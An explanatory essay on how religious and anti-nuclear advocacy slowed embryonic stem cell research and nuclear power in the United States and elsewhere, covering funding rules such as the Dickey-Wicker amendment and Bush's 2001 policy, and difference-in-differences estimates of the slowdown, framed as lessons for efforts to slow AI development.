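# How Advocacy Has Slowed Technologies: Stem Cells, Nuclear Power and the Lessons for Slowing AI

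## What it means to slow a technology, and how a slowdown is measured

Advocacy is organised effort by people outside a research field, or by dissenters within it, to change what funders, regulators, courts, voters, buyers or scientists do. Much of it promotes technology, as when patients' groups lobby for medical research or manufacturers lobby for subsidies. Some campaigns oppose a technology, and when they succeed they cause a slowdown, which means less research, development or use of that technology than there would have been without the opposition.

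Most of the evidence on how advocacy slows a technology comes from two campaigns. Religious groups in the United States opposed research that destroys human embryos, and the dispute reached national politics in the 1990s. Opponents of nuclear power began by protesting against individual plants in the early 1960s and later changed energy policy in several countries. People who want to know whether anyone could slow artificial intelligence (AI) have recently been reading about both campaigns. The research group AI Impacts collects such cases in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, partly to predict how attitudes to potentially dangerous AI systems might affect AI development.

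### Embryonic stem cells and the objection to them

Three to five days after fertilisation, a human embryo is a blastocyst, a mostly hollow ball of cells about the size of the dot on an "i". A cluster inside it, the inner cell mass, would normally form every tissue of the body, according to A Closer Look at Stem Cells' *Embryonic Stem Cells*. *Stem Cell Basics*, a guide from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency, puts the cluster at about 30 cells. Researchers remove these cells, which destroys the embryo, and grow them in a dish of nutrient broth. The cells can divide indefinitely while staying pluripotent, meaning able to become any cell type in the body. A culture that grows for many months without specialising or developing genetic abnormalities counts as a cell line. Laboratories can freeze batches of a line and ship them to one another,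 according to *Stem Cell Basics*, so a single embryo can supply many research groups. This later made possible a political compromise in which the government paid for work on existing lines but not on new ones.

James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin derived the first human embryonic stem cell lines in 1998, from embryos created by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) that fertility patients no longer needed. Scientists hoped to grow replacement tissue for people with Parkinson's disease, diabetes or spinal injuries. Opponents held that an embryo is a human being at a very early stage, and that killing it for research is wrong however great the benefit. The Southern Baptist Convention, an American Protestant denomination, took this position in its *Resolution on Human Embryonic and Stem Cell Research* (1999). The Catholic bishops of the United States voted 191 to 1 for a statement that called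 the use of embryos "gravely immoral", as O'Brien (2008) reported in *U.S. bishops call stem cell research 'gravely immoral'*. The statement, the USCCB's *On Embryonic Stem Cell Research* (2008), pointed to adult tissue, cord blood and placenta as sources of stem cells that harm no one.

Religious groups were divided over stem cell research. Pew Research Center's *Religious Groups' Official Positions on Stem Cell Research* (2008) lists the National Association of Evangelicals and the Lutheran Church-Missouri Synod among the opponents, but it also lists a Reconstructionist Jewish resolution in support and an Orthodox Jewish statement welcoming a 2005 bill to widen the research. The argument against the research did not strictly depend on religion. The New Atlantis' *The Stem Cell Debates*, a long account sympathetic to the objectors, presents a secular argument that the embryo is human life,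 that human life has rights, and that researchers therefore should not destroy it. Both sides wanted cures, but many supporters of the research rejected the first or second step of this argument because they regarded the embryo as a clump of cells with no more moral standing than other tissue.

### Nuclear reactors and the movement against them

A nuclear power plant makes electricity much as a coal plant does, but with a different source of heat. Inside the reactor, atoms of a heavy element, usually uranium, split into lighter ones and release energy, a process called fission. The heat boils water, and the steam drives a turbine that turns a generator. The plant emits no carbon dioxide while it runs and needs very little fuel, but its spent fuel stays dangerously radioactive for a very long time.

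AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) lists the main worries about nuclear power: accidents can release radioactive material, the technology can help countries build nuclear weapons, waste must be kept safe for longer than most institutions last, and cooling water can warm nearby rivers and lakes. AI Impacts considers the public fear of radiation disproportionate, since air pollution from coal kills far more people. That view may affect its account of the anti-nuclear movement.

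The movement against nuclear power began locally. Residents near San Francisco fought a plant proposed for Bodega Bay, and its backers gave up in the early 1960s. Protesters in Germany fought a comparable battle at Wyhl. AI Impacts traces national organisations, including Friends of the Earth in the United States and the German Green Party, back to local protests of this kind. A group that had stopped one plant had members, experience and a reason to think it could stop another.

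### Research, development and deployment

The two movements objected to different stages of a technology. Opponents of embryo research thought the experiments themselves were wrong, whether or not they led to a treatment, while opponents of nuclear power mostly feared operating plants.

Governments count research spending using definitions in the *Frascati Manual 2015*, a statistical handbook from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Basic research seeks new knowledge without any particular application in view. Applied research seeks new knowledge for a specific practical aim. Experimental development uses existing knowledge to make new products or processes, or to improve old ones. Deployment is a further step, in which people build the product in quantity, sell it and use it.

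A campaign can affect one stage of a technology and leave another almost untouched. American fertility clinics kept creating and freezing surplus embryos throughout the fight over stem cells. The Southern Baptists condemned destructive embryo research in 1999. Their resolution lamenting the destruction of embryos in routine fertility treatment, described in PBS's *What you need to know about the Southern Baptists' resolution on IVF* (2024), came 25 years later. Even within research, as The New Atlantis stresses, the national dispute was about federal money, and scientists with private or state funds could lawfully continue.

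However, the stages affect one another. The OECD cautions that they do not follow a fixed order, since development work can also inform basic research. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, which flags some of its claims as speculative, argues that blocking deployment also held back nuclear development. Builders who complete fewer plants learn less about building them cheaply and safely, so later plants cost more than they otherwise would and fewer customers order them. On this account, a movement that opposed only deployment could still have slowed the laboratories' work.

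### From an objection to lost output

Technologies can keep growing even when many people object to them. An objection slows a technology only when someone organises a campaign around it and the campaign gets a decision-maker to withhold something the technology needs. Output then falls, whether it is counted in papers, patents, reactors or patients treated.

Decision-makers can slow a technology by withholding different resources. A legislature can refuse money, and a regulator can refuse permission. A court or a licensing board can cause delays, which are costly for a company paying interest on a half-built plant. Buyers can choose something else. Colleagues can withdraw their respect, which is the least visible of these resources but sometimes a powerful one. AI Impacts imagines a drug company that defies regulators and medical ethics by infecting volunteers with covid to test a vaccine,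 and guesses that losing its reputation among doctors would hurt the company more than any fine.

Decision-makers also have their own reasons to listen to objectors. AI Impacts observes that regulators take the blame if they approve something that goes wrong but get little credit if it goes well, and hardly anyone holds them to account for refusing something useful.

Advocacy can fail to slow a technology at any stage. France had significant anti-nuclear protests, but after the 1973 oil crisis the government adopted a huge reactor programme without public or parliamentary debate, and the protesters could not persuade anyone in power. In the stem cell case, the dispute is about a later stage, whether withholding federal money reduced research. *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune*, published in The Scientist, presents the contrarian view that American federal limits increased stem cell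 funding worldwide because they prompted state governments, companies and philanthropists to contribute. If so, the limits led to more of the research that their supporters opposed.

Tracing each step also guards against crediting campaigners with delays that had other causes. Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), collects dozens of technologies that people delayed or dropped, many of which never met an organised opponent. Weavers worked for some five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Maas also warns that deliberate restraint may be more common than it looks, because unbuilt technologies get little attention and later observers tend to assume that they would never have worked. Even a close reading of the record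 can leave the cause of a delay unclear. AI Impacts is unsure whether activists deliberately used safety rules to make American nuclear plants unaffordable or whether the regulator simply had no incentive to keep costs down.

### Delay, diversion and abandonment

Suppose a campaign succeeds and a country produces 40 fewer papers on a subject in a given year. Different things may have happened to the missing papers.

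Slowing a technology can lead to delay, diversion or abandonment. In a delay, scientists do the work later, once a moratorium (a temporary halt) ends or new money arrives. Diversion takes two forms. In a bypass, scientists use another technical route that avoids the feature opponents disliked, and in a relocation, other scientists do the work in another state or country. Abandonment means that nobody ever does the work. Italy is a clear case, having shut all four of its nuclear plants by 1990 after a referendum and built none since. Maas distinguishes delay from restraint, which he defines as a decision to hold back a technology, or at least its deployment, indefinitely.

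While a technology is halted, observers often cannot tell whether it has been delayed or abandoned. Japan shut down all its reactors after the Fukushima accident of 2011 and later restarted some of them. Someone measuring the slowdown while all the reactors were off would have found no nuclear electricity and could not have been sure that any would return.

How much diversion matters depends on the original objection. A religious opponent of embryo destruction gets nearly everything he wants if scientists switch to a method that spares embryos, even if the switch speeds up the science. He gains nothing if the research moves abroad, because he objects as much to destroying an embryo in Singapore as in Boston. A family worried about a nearby reactor may be content to see it built on another continent, but a campaigner who fears the spread of nuclear weapons might consider that worse than the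 original plan. National figures don't show this diversion. If a country publishes 40 fewer papers but foreign laboratories write 30 of them, the worldwide loss is only 10.

### Estimating what would have happened otherwise

Opposition has slowed a technology if the technology developed more slowly than it would have had the opposition never arisen. Researchers call that alternative the counterfactual, and nobody can observe it. Without an estimate of it, raw numbers can easily mislead, because a field may grow and still be far behind where it would have been.

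Take an invented example. A government restricts funding for one field of biology and leaves a similar field alone. The year before the rule, scientists in each field publish 100 papers. A few years later the counts look like this:

| | Before the rule | After the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted field | 100 | 120 | +20 |
| Free field | 100 | 160 | +60 |

Someone who looked only at the restricted field would see growth of 20 papers and might conclude that the rule did no harm. But the free field grew by 60. If the restricted field would have grown by the same amount, it would have reached 100 + 60 = 160 papers. It reached 120, so the estimated loss is 40. One can get the same answer by subtracting one change from the other:

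(120 − 100) − (160 − 100) = 20 − 60 = −40

This method is called difference-in-differences. *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) calls it arguably the most popular research design for estimating causal effects without a true experiment. The second subtraction removes whatever affected both fields alike, such as a general rise in the number of scientists.

The calculation is trivial, and everything depends on the assumption behind it. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, name it parallel trends: without the rule, the average outcome in both groups would have changed by the same amount. In their notation, Y₁(0) and Y₂(0) are the outcomes before and after if no rule applies, D = 1 marks the restricted group, D = 0 marks the free one, and E means an average:

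E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | D = 1] = E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | D = 0]

The two groups can start at different levels, as long as they would have changed by the same amount without the rule. Nobody can check this directly, because the rule did apply to the restricted group, so nobody observed Y₂(0), its later outcome without the rule.

The estimate therefore depends heavily on the comparison field. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, applied the method to the American funding rule of August 2001 and set three tests for a comparison field: the policy must not affect it, it must resemble the affected field beforehand, and its later path must be a fair guide to what the affected field would have done without the policy. They mainly used RNA interference, a way of silencing genes that biologists discovered at about the same time. They followed citations to key early papers in both fields, in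 the United States and abroad, and estimated that American embryonic stem cell research fell 35 to 40 percent short of its expected level, mostly in the first years.

The usual defense of parallel trends, showing that the two groups moved together before the policy, is weaker than it seems. *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) points out that earlier trends are evidence only about the earlier period, and Roth and colleagues add that the usual tests often lack the statistical power to detect a real divergence. In the invented example, suppose the free field happened to get a new instrument that accounted for 20 of its 60 extra papers. The true loss would then be 20 papers, half the estimate, and data from before the rule would not reveal the mistake.

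Two further conditions matter especially when advocacy is the cause. The policy must have no effect before it begins, and it must not affect the comparison group. Campaigns make the first condition harder to meet because they are public for years before they win anything. Furman and colleagues treat the 2001 decision as unexpected, and its exact terms may well have been. But The New Atlantis recounts that members of an NIH advisory committee were already worried in December 1994 that the incoming Congress would restrict money for embryo research. If such worries had kept scientists out of the restricted field before the policy began, so that it published 100 papers instead of 110, the true loss in the example would be 50 rather than 40.

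Spillover pushes the estimate the other way and can make a slowdown look bigger than it was. If ten of the free field's 160 papers came from scientists who had moved there to escape the rule, both fields would have reached 150 without the rule. The restricted field would then have lost 30 papers, but the two fields together would have lost only 20.

When the groups start at different levels, the estimated slowdown can depend on whether growth is measured in papers or in percentages. Suppose the restricted field grows from 50 papers to 70, while the free one again grows from 100 to 160. If the restricted field had added as many papers as the free one, it would have reached 110, so the shortfall is 40 papers. If it had grown by the same percentage, it would have reached 80, a shortfall of 10. An analyst has to justify the choice of measure using knowledge of how the fields grow.

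Slowdowns in nuclear power can rarely be measured even this precisely. American safety rules tightened over many years instead of on one August day, and there was no closely matched technology that regulators left alone. AI Impacts compares countries instead. Building a reactor in South Korea costs about a quarter of what it costs in the United States, and by the group's rough calculation, Korean building costs would lower the price of American nuclear electricity from about $150 to about $60 per megawatt-hour. But South Korea also differs from the United States in wages, supply chains and how regularly its builders have had work, and a comparison of two countries cannot separate the effect of opposition from the effects of these other differences.

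## How religious opposition cut public money for embryo research

Religious opponents repeatedly persuaded the American federal government not to fund research on human embryos, though they never persuaded it to outlaw the research. The lack of funding hurt scientists badly, because the federal government is the country's largest funder of medical research and many academic laboratories depend on its grants.

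### A required review that no board could give

The first halt in funding arose from the abortion dispute. After the Supreme Court legalised abortion nationwide in 1973, some members of Congress worried that researchers would experiment on aborted fetuses, and the federal health department stopped funding work on fetuses and living embryos. Rules issued in 1975 let the department fund IVF research only after an Ethics Advisory Board had reviewed the proposal, according to *Monitoring Stem Cell Research* (2004), a report by President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics. New grants stopped that August, and experiments virtually ceased without the money, according to Time's *HEW panel urges lifting of U.S. ban on IVF research*.

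In 1979 the board concluded that IVF research was ethically acceptable if it stopped at 14 days of embryo development and used eggs and sperm from married couples. It gave no advice on whether the government should fund it. The department took no action on the report and let the board's charter expire in 1980, but the rule requiring the board's review stayed in force. No later administration appointed a new board, so the NIH could not fund IVF or embryo research until Congress repealed the requirement in 1993.

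It is unclear whether campaigners caused the department to dissolve the board. The Congressional Research Service's history *Stem Cell Research* quotes an account in which the department did so "for other reasons". The campaigners' influence on the failure to replace the board is clearer. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that a House subcommittee blamed the lack of money on pressure from the anti-abortion movement, and the administrations of the 1980s also opposed abortion. Those administrations could halt funding without a vote in Congress by leaving the board empty.

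### The 1994 panel and the Dickey-Wicker amendment

After the requirement was removed, the NIH asked a Human Embryo Research Panel which kinds of embryo research deserved funding. In *Embryo Research and In Vitro Fertilization*, his testimony for the Catholic bishops, Doerflinger (1994) told the panel that people who wanted to "keep politics out of science" often meant keeping out ethical concern for the human subject. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that panel members received hate mail and threats, that an anti-abortion group in Pittsburgh sued to stop their deliberations, and that the NIH hired security guards for a meeting.

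The panel concluded in its September 1994 report that an early embryo deserves serious moral consideration as a developing form of human life but does not have the moral status of an infant. On that view, a good enough medical purpose can justify destroying an embryo. The panel recommended funding research on embryos left over from fertility treatment and, under limited conditions, on embryos created for research. An NIH advisory committee accepted the report unanimously on 2 December. President Clinton then refused money for creating embryos but let the NIH go ahead with plans for research on leftover ones.

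This left most of the recommendations standing, so the American Life League, an anti-abortion group, took its case to Congress, as the Catholic League reported at the time. Republicans had just won majorities in both houses. Before the NIH had approved a single embryo grant, Congress added a clause to the law that sets the health department's budget. The clause, known as the Dickey-Wicker amendment after the two Republican representatives who wrote it, took effect in January 1996. It forbids the department to spend its funds on:

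- creating human embryos for research, or
- research in which embryos "are destroyed, discarded, or knowingly subjected to risk of injury or death" beyond what the law allows for fetuses in the womb.

The amendment defines embryos broadly, to include organisms that scientists produce by fertilisation, by cloning or by prompting an egg to develop without sperm. Congress widened the definition in 1997 to include organisms derived from ordinary body cells, presumably because of Dolly the cloned sheep, according to The New Atlantis' *Stem Cell Research Funding*. The amendment expires with the annual budget law that contains it, but Congress has kept renewing it under majorities of both parties, and a president who wants to get rid of it has to veto the health budget.

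### Paying for the cells but not for the embryo's destruction

In 1998 Thomson used private money to isolate human embryonic stem cells, which raised the new question of whether the amendment covered research on the cells themselves. A stem cell line is not an embryo, although deriving one meant destroying an embryo. In January 1999 Harriet Rabb, the health department's chief lawyer, advised that the NIH could therefore pay for research on the cells, as long as private money had paid for deriving them.

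Seventy members of the House of Representatives asked the health secretary to overrule her, Baptist Press reported. *Science Over Politics* (1999), a reply by scientists in the journal *Science*, described the request as a call to ban all research on such cells, although the dispute was about funding. For the next ten years, both sides blurred the difference between banning the research and denying it public money.

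Some supporters of the research also criticised Rabb's distinction. Clinton's own National Bioethics Advisory Commission thought scientists could not neatly separate deriving the cells from using them, and recommended funding both. Opponents of the research agreed that the two went together, but concluded that the government should fund neither. The NIH nevertheless adopted Rabb's reading, received about 50,000 public comments on its draft guidelines and began accepting applications in August 2000. Bush took office before the NIH had awarded any grants, and his administration suspended the process.

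### The case each side put to Bush

The US Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB) campaigned against the guidelines. In the USCCB's letter to Congress, *Public Funding of Destructive Embryonic Stem Cell Research* (2001), Bishop Joseph Fiorenza argued that government must not treat a living human being as "a mere means for benefit to others". He repeated Dostoevsky's question of whether it would be right to build a world without suffering if that required torturing one innocent child to death. He also argued that adult stem cells had already helped hundreds of thousands of patients, while embryonic ones had helped nobody. However, he wrote that the decision was not mainly about medical benefits, so his moral objection would have applied even if embryonic stem cells had produced cures.

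Eighty Nobel laureates wrote to Bush in February 2001 asking him to fund the research. Its supporters, including many patients' groups, stressed the hope of new treatments and pointed to the embryos in clinic freezers. Patients would never use many of these embryos, which would probably be discarded if they didn't go to research. More than 200 House members later made this argument to Bush, citing an estimate of 400,000 frozen embryos.

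Supporters argued that the embryos would be discarded anyway. The bishops replied in USCCB's *Ethical Concerns Regarding New Developments in Embryo Research* that the government cannot treat some lives as disposable merely because someone else plans to discard them. This reply works if an embryo has the moral standing of a person, since nobody thinks doctors may experiment on a patient because he is about to die anyway. If an embryo has much less standing, the supporters' argument is very strong. The disagreement was about moral standing, which more evidence about stem cells could not have settled.

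Both camps exaggerated what stem cells could do for patients. The New Atlantis traces the popular claim that stem cells could help 100 million Americans to a patient advocate who had added up everyone with heart disease, cancer, diabetes and several other conditions. On the other side, the biologist David Prentice circulated a list of 65 diseases that he said adult stem cells could treat. Three scientists objected in *Science* that most of those treatments were unproven.

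### What the 2001 rule allowed and forbade

On 9 August 2001, Bush announced that the government would pay for research on embryonic stem cell lines only if the lines already existed. Two days later, he said in *The President's Radio Address* (2001) that for these lines "the life and death decision has already been made". Each line also had to come from a surplus embryo from fertility treatment, and the donors had to have given informed consent and received no financial inducement.

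| Work | Federal money | Private or state money |
|---|---|---|
| Research on an eligible line from before 9 August 2001 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Research on a newer line | Refused | Allowed |
| Destroying an embryo to derive a new line | Refused | Allowed |
| Creating or cloning embryos for research | Refused | Allowed |

The right-hand column shows federal law, which prohibited none of this work. A few states had their own bans, including Louisiana, which prohibited research on IVF embryos. Senator John Kerry, running against Bush in 2004, wrongly called the policy a "far-reaching ban on stem cell research". Bush's administration was the first to fund human embryonic stem cell research, though only on the older lines. The NIH spent about $10.7 million on it in fiscal 2002 and $88 million in 2008.

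The cut-off date followed from the moral problem Bush was trying to solve. The President's Council on Bioethics compared the policy with an old test for whether someone may benefit from a past wrong without sharing the guilt. The person must not have taken part in the wrong, must not encourage anyone to repeat it, and must reaffirm the principle it violated. Promising to fund future lines would have failed the second condition by giving laboratories a reason to destroy more embryos.

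The bishops rejected this reasoning. On the night of the speech, Fiorenza called the trade-off "morally unacceptable" in USCCB's *Catholic Bishops Criticize Bush Policy on Embryo Research* (2001). USCCB's longer critique, *President Bush's Stem Cell Decision*, argued that researchers had destroyed the embryos in anticipation of federal grants, so the grants would reward them for it. It also predicted that scientists would find the first lines inadequate and ask for newer ones, whose embryos would by then be "dead already" too. Cardinal Bevilacqua was less critical, saying in *Statement by Anthony Cardinal Bevilacqua* (2001) that he would have preferred no funding at all but was grateful that Bush had refused to pay for research that required destroying more embryos.

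The prediction about scientists' demands came true fairly quickly, partly because there were far fewer usable lines than Bush had said. He spoke of more than 60, and the NIH eventually listed 78, but some existed only as frozen stock, and laboratories had to negotiate a contract with the owner of each line they wanted. Researchers could obtain one line in the summer of 2002, twelve by the autumn of 2003, and 21 in the end. Irving Weissman, a Stanford stem cell researcher, had said that nobody would complain about ten to fifteen lines, but in 2003, with eleven available, he complained that their donors were "the white, the rich, and the infertile". Scientists also found the old lines harder to work with and less genetically stable than new ones.

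### Private money and separate accounts

A scientist with an NIH grant could still study a newer line, but no federal money could support the work, even indirectly. According to NIH's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, the grant could not pay for staff time spent on those cells, equipment and supplies bought for them, travel to a conference to present the results, or any of the project's share of the building's running costs.

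Kenney (2005), a lawyer who specialised in federal grants, explained the accounting with an invented university in the guide *How to Conduct Non-Federal Stem Cell Research*. The university spends $50 million a year on direct research costs such as salaries and supplies, including $35 million for federal projects and $1 million for stem cell lines ineligible for federal funding. Each dollar of direct costs adds 60 cents of overhead for buildings, electricity and administration. The stem cell work therefore costs $1.6 million, none of which can come from the university's federal grants. The same principle applies to staff time. If a professor spends half her time on an NIH grant and 30 percent on ineligible cells, the university may charge half her salary to the NIH but must pay for the 30 percent with other money.

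The rule did not require separate rooms. The NIH told researchers that they could even derive new lines in their ordinary university laboratories if they kept the costs separate. *US stem cell rules clarified* (Brickley, 2002) reported that the agency had posted similar advice in March 2002. Yet the Congressional Research Service writes that research groups had to build duplicate laboratories, and many scientists said the same. *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* (Wilkie) listed the burdens of such work as raising private money and setting up a separate laboratory with new staff, equipment and supplies. It quoted Fred Gage of the Salk Institute in San Diego as saying he was "limiting my effort in this field".

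Kenney's guide helps explain why institutions did more than the rule demanded. A second laboratory was wasteful, but it was easy to explain to a hostile congressman. An honest bookkeeping error would probably have cost a university little more than a refund. But an accusation of spending taxpayers' money on forbidden embryo research could have damaged its reputation, and Kenney thought that in an extreme case the government might suspend its funding. The hypothetical university in his guide would have risked $35 million in federal projects for $1 million in stem cell work.

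### Two vetoes and a repeal

Supporters of the research tried to change the rule through Congress. Both houses passed a bill to fund work on newer stem cell lines from donated surplus embryos, but Bush vetoed it on 19 July 2006, in the first veto of his presidency. He announced the veto alongside children who had been adopted as spare IVF embryos. Congress passed a similar bill the next year. Bush vetoed it on 20 June 2007 and ordered the NIH to support methods of making stem cells without harming embryos.

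By then his own NIH director, Elias Zerhouni, had publicly disagreed with the policy. Zerhouni told a Senate hearing in March 2007 that he could not see how research could keep its momentum with only the stem cell lines eligible for federal funding, and that claims that adult stem cells had as much potential as embryonic ones, or more, did not "hold scientific water".

The 2001 rule was a presidential policy, so the next president could cancel it without Congress. Barack Obama did so on 9 March 2009. New NIH guidelines that July allowed federal funding for research on stem cell lines whenever they were created, if they came from surplus fertility-clinic embryos and met detailed consent requirements. By January 2013 the NIH had approved 200 lines.

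Obama could not cancel the Dickey-Wicker amendment, so federal money still could not pay for deriving a new stem cell line, and some of the bookkeeping continued. The University of Michigan's *Guidance for Research with Human Embryonic Stem Cells Ineligible for Federal Funding*, which refers to the 2009 guidelines, tells scientists to tag equipment used for such work and leave the laboratory space out of the university's overhead claims.

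### Seventeen days without new grants

In August 2009, opponents sued the health department over the new guidelines. The plaintiffs in *Sherley v. Sebelius* included an embryo adoption agency, a Christian medical association and two scientists who worked on adult stem cells, James Sherley and Theresa Deisher. Judge Royce Lamberth at first dismissed the case, ruling that the guidelines had not harmed any of them. An appeals court ruled that the two scientists could sue because they would now face more competition for NIH money.

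The plaintiffs argued that Rabb's distinction had always been wrong. The amendment prohibits funding "research in which" embryos are destroyed, and Lamberth agreed that deriving the cells was an integral step in any research on them. On 23 August 2010 he ordered the department to stop funding embryonic stem cell research.

His order went much further than Bush's policy. The NIH told its own scientists to halt eight projects, most or all of which used lines that Bush had approved. University researchers could keep spending grants they had already received, but the NIH suspended action on new ones. The NIH's director, Francis Collins, warned that the ruling could do "irreparable damage" to the field.

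An appeals court suspended the order on 9 September, after 17 days. The appeals judges later accepted the government's narrower reading of "research", and the Supreme Court declined to take the case in January 2013. The lawsuit had lasted more than three years, and a scientist deciding in 2011 whether to build a career on these cells could not know whether federal funding for them would continue. The New Atlantis, which sympathised with the plaintiffs' moral position, said this uncertainty might have delayed some projects.

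### Fetal tissue: restricted, freed and barred again

Funding for fetal tissue research has changed even more plainly with the party in the White House. Scientists use tissue from aborted fetuses to study HIV, cancer and early development, and abortion opponents object to its source. The Reagan administration imposed a funding moratorium in 1988, and Clinton lifted it in 1993.

In June 2019 the first Trump administration ended research using human fetal tissue in the NIH's own laboratories, citing "the dignity of human life from conception to natural death". Outside scientists could still apply for grants, but they had to explain why no other tissue would do, and a new ethics board had to review their proposals. Hank Greely, a Stanford bioethicist, said that year that the rules did much of what abortion opponents wanted while letting the administration deny that it had completely banned the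 research, according to The Scientist's *NIH Announces Details of Human Fetal Tissue Research Restrictions*. In 2020 the board recommended against funding 13 of the 14 proposals it considered, according to *NIH Prohibits Use of Federal Funds for Research Involving Human Fetal Tissue* (2026), a summary by the law firm Ropes & Gray.

The Biden administration removed these restrictions in April 2021, but funding did not recover. HealthDay (2026) reported that NIH spending on projects using fetal tissue fell from $115 million in 2018 to $53 million across 77 projects in 2024. According to the NIH, alternatives such as organoids (small organ-like structures grown from cells) improved over the same years. Some researchers may have switched to these, and others may have hesitated to start projects that the next president could stop. The spending totals don't show how much each contributed to the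 decline.

Anyone who did hesitate for that reason turned out to be right. The second Trump administration declined to renew 17 fetal tissue projects in September 2025. On 22 January 2026 the NIH barred the use of its funds for any research on tissue from elective abortions, in its own laboratories or elsewhere. Anti-abortion groups had long urged this, according to *Trump administration halts use of human fetal tissue in NIH-funded research*, an Associated Press report in The Independent. Scientists may still use NIH money to study tissue from miscarriages and stillbirths, or cell lines made from fetal cells years ago. Like the embryo rules, the ban applies to federal money and does not make the research illegal.

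The official justification had changed since 2019. Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH's director, mentioned "the values of the American people" but mainly presented the ban as a way to modernise science, and the agency cited "limited resources" in its notice. Fierce Biotech's *NIH imposes full ban of aborted fetal tissue in research* noted that Congress was planning to raise the agency's budget to a record $49 billion. The International Society for Stem Cell Research replied that organoids often complement fetal tissue but cannot yet fully replace it. The NIH is now considering whether newer methods could also replace embryonic stem cells, and has stopped approving new lines in the meantime. Ropes & Gray expects changing the rules for those cells would affect even more scientists than the fetal tissue ban did.

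## How much embryonic stem cell research slowed, and where it went

How much the 2001 rule slowed American scientists depended on how many found non-federal funding, and how quickly. Researchers who have tried to measure the slowdown from published papers disagree about how large it was, and some doubt there was much of one.

Early studies suggested that American research was lagging. Owen-Smith and McCormick (2006), in *An International Gap in Human ES Cell Research*, argued that the American share of the field's papers had started to fall in 2001. Levine (2008) compared the field with others. Americans published 36 percent of papers on human embryonic stem cells, compared with 47 percent of those on RNA interference and 46 percent of those in molecular biology, according to *The impact of federal policy on global competition in stem cell research*, the Harvard Stem Cell Institute's summary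 of his work.

### Citations to the founding papers

Furman and colleagues based their estimate of a 35 to 40 percent shortfall on citations to 16 papers on human embryonic stem cells and 51 papers on RNA interference. They took the stem cell papers from a review that the NIH published in June 2001, and the RNA interference papers from a list compiled by a company that sold products for that research. Because scientists normally cite the discoveries they build on, the team treated each later citation as a piece of follow-on research. It assigned the citing paper to the country of its contact author.

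The design adds a comparison between countries to ordinary difference-in-differences. Suppose that before 2001 American and foreign scientists cite the founding papers in both fields equally often. Afterwards they still cite the RNA interference papers equally often, but Americans cite the stem cell papers only 41 times for every 100 citations from abroad. The estimated American shortfall would then be 59 percent, the figure the team found for 2002 and 2003. The team repeated the analysis with two other comparison groups: papers published next to the stem cell papers in the same journals, and papers on adult or animal stem cells.

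| Estimated American shortfall | Against RNA interference | Against neighbouring papers | Against other stem cell papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% | 37% | 28% (not significant) |
| 2002–2003 | 59% | 46% | 36% |
| 2004–2007 | 29% | 23% | none |

All three comparisons show a dip in 2002 and 2003 followed by a recovery, though the depth of the dip varies a lot. By 2007 the gap with RNA interference was no longer statistically significant. Furman and colleagues distrust the last column because scientists could easily switch from human embryonic cells to mouse or adult ones. But switching would have raised American output in the comparison group and made the gap look bigger, yet that column's gap is the smallest of the three. Perhaps the dispute discouraged American stem cell research generally, or RNA interference is too demanding a comparison.

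The rule was also announced too late to explain much of the 51 percent shortfall for the whole of 2001, since it came in August and a project takes roughly six months to a year to reach publication. Furman and colleagues suggest that the close presidential election of 2000 had already made researchers nervous, and they accept that this uncertainty may have caused some of the decline they measured. Their yearly estimates also put American output 36 percent below the expected level in 1999, before either the election or the rule. That figure is imprecise, but it shows how much the numbers can vary in such a new field.

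The recovery was uneven. Researchers at the 25 top-ranked American universities fell about 33 percent short on average and then caught up almost completely. Those at other American institutions fell 46 percent short and had made up only part of the loss by 2007. Wealthy universities could raise private money, but it took a few years. Harvard's stem cell institute, founded in 2004, gave out nearly $1.8 million in grants in 2005 and had about $50 million in donor support by 2006. Foreign partners helped too. Papers Americans wrote with foreign co-authors fell in 2001 but showed no measurable loss afterwards, while papers with only American authors fell further.

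### Counts of papers

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, counted papers instead of citations. They searched Scopus, a database of scientific articles, and found 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells up to 2010. American institutions accounted for 34 percent of these, the same as their share in RNA interference, compared with 29 percent in other stem cell research from 1999 to 2010. They concluded that, after a brief lag, the rule had no significant effect on the total amount of American research.

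A group based at Germany's Robert Koch Institute reached a similar conclusion by checking papers by hand and counting only those that reported experiments with the cells. In *Human Embryonic Stem Cell Lines and Their Use in International Research*, Löser, Schirm and colleagues (2010) found 989 such papers by the end of 2008, 41 percent of them from American groups. In *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells*, Löser, Kobold and colleagues (2012) found that the American share had held steady, at 41.2 percent for 2002 to 2006 and 41.6 percent for the next five years. They were responding to DeRouen and colleagues (2012), who thought in *The Race Is On* that American publication had begun to lag between 2008 and 2010.

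### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the period each team emphasises. Vakili and colleagues found only 42 papers from the field's first five years, about 2 percent of their total. If Americans wrote 14 of those but would have written 28 without the rule, the rule would have lowered their share of all papers up to 2010 from 34.5 percent to 34. Most of the papers came from the later boom years, so the finding of no overall effect is compatible with a severe early slump in American output.

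The two methods give conflicting results for 2003. Furman and colleagues place the low point in that year, with American output at about 40 percent of the expected level. Löser and colleagues counted 31 experimental papers worldwide that year and attributed 14 of them, or 45 percent, to American groups, a higher share than in 2004 or 2005. Their count shows no sign of a collapse, although with so few papers, a difference of three or four would have changed the share noticeably.

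Citation counts are also an imperfect measure of how many experiments were done. Löser and colleagues point out that reviews and commentaries cite the first stem cell paper without reporting new work, while many later experimental papers don't cite it. Commentaries need no embryos and little money, so including them should have made the rule's effect look smaller. The omission of later experiments is more worrying, because if American laboratories moved on sooner to problems whose literature cited newer papers, a count of citations to the founding papers would miss some of their work.

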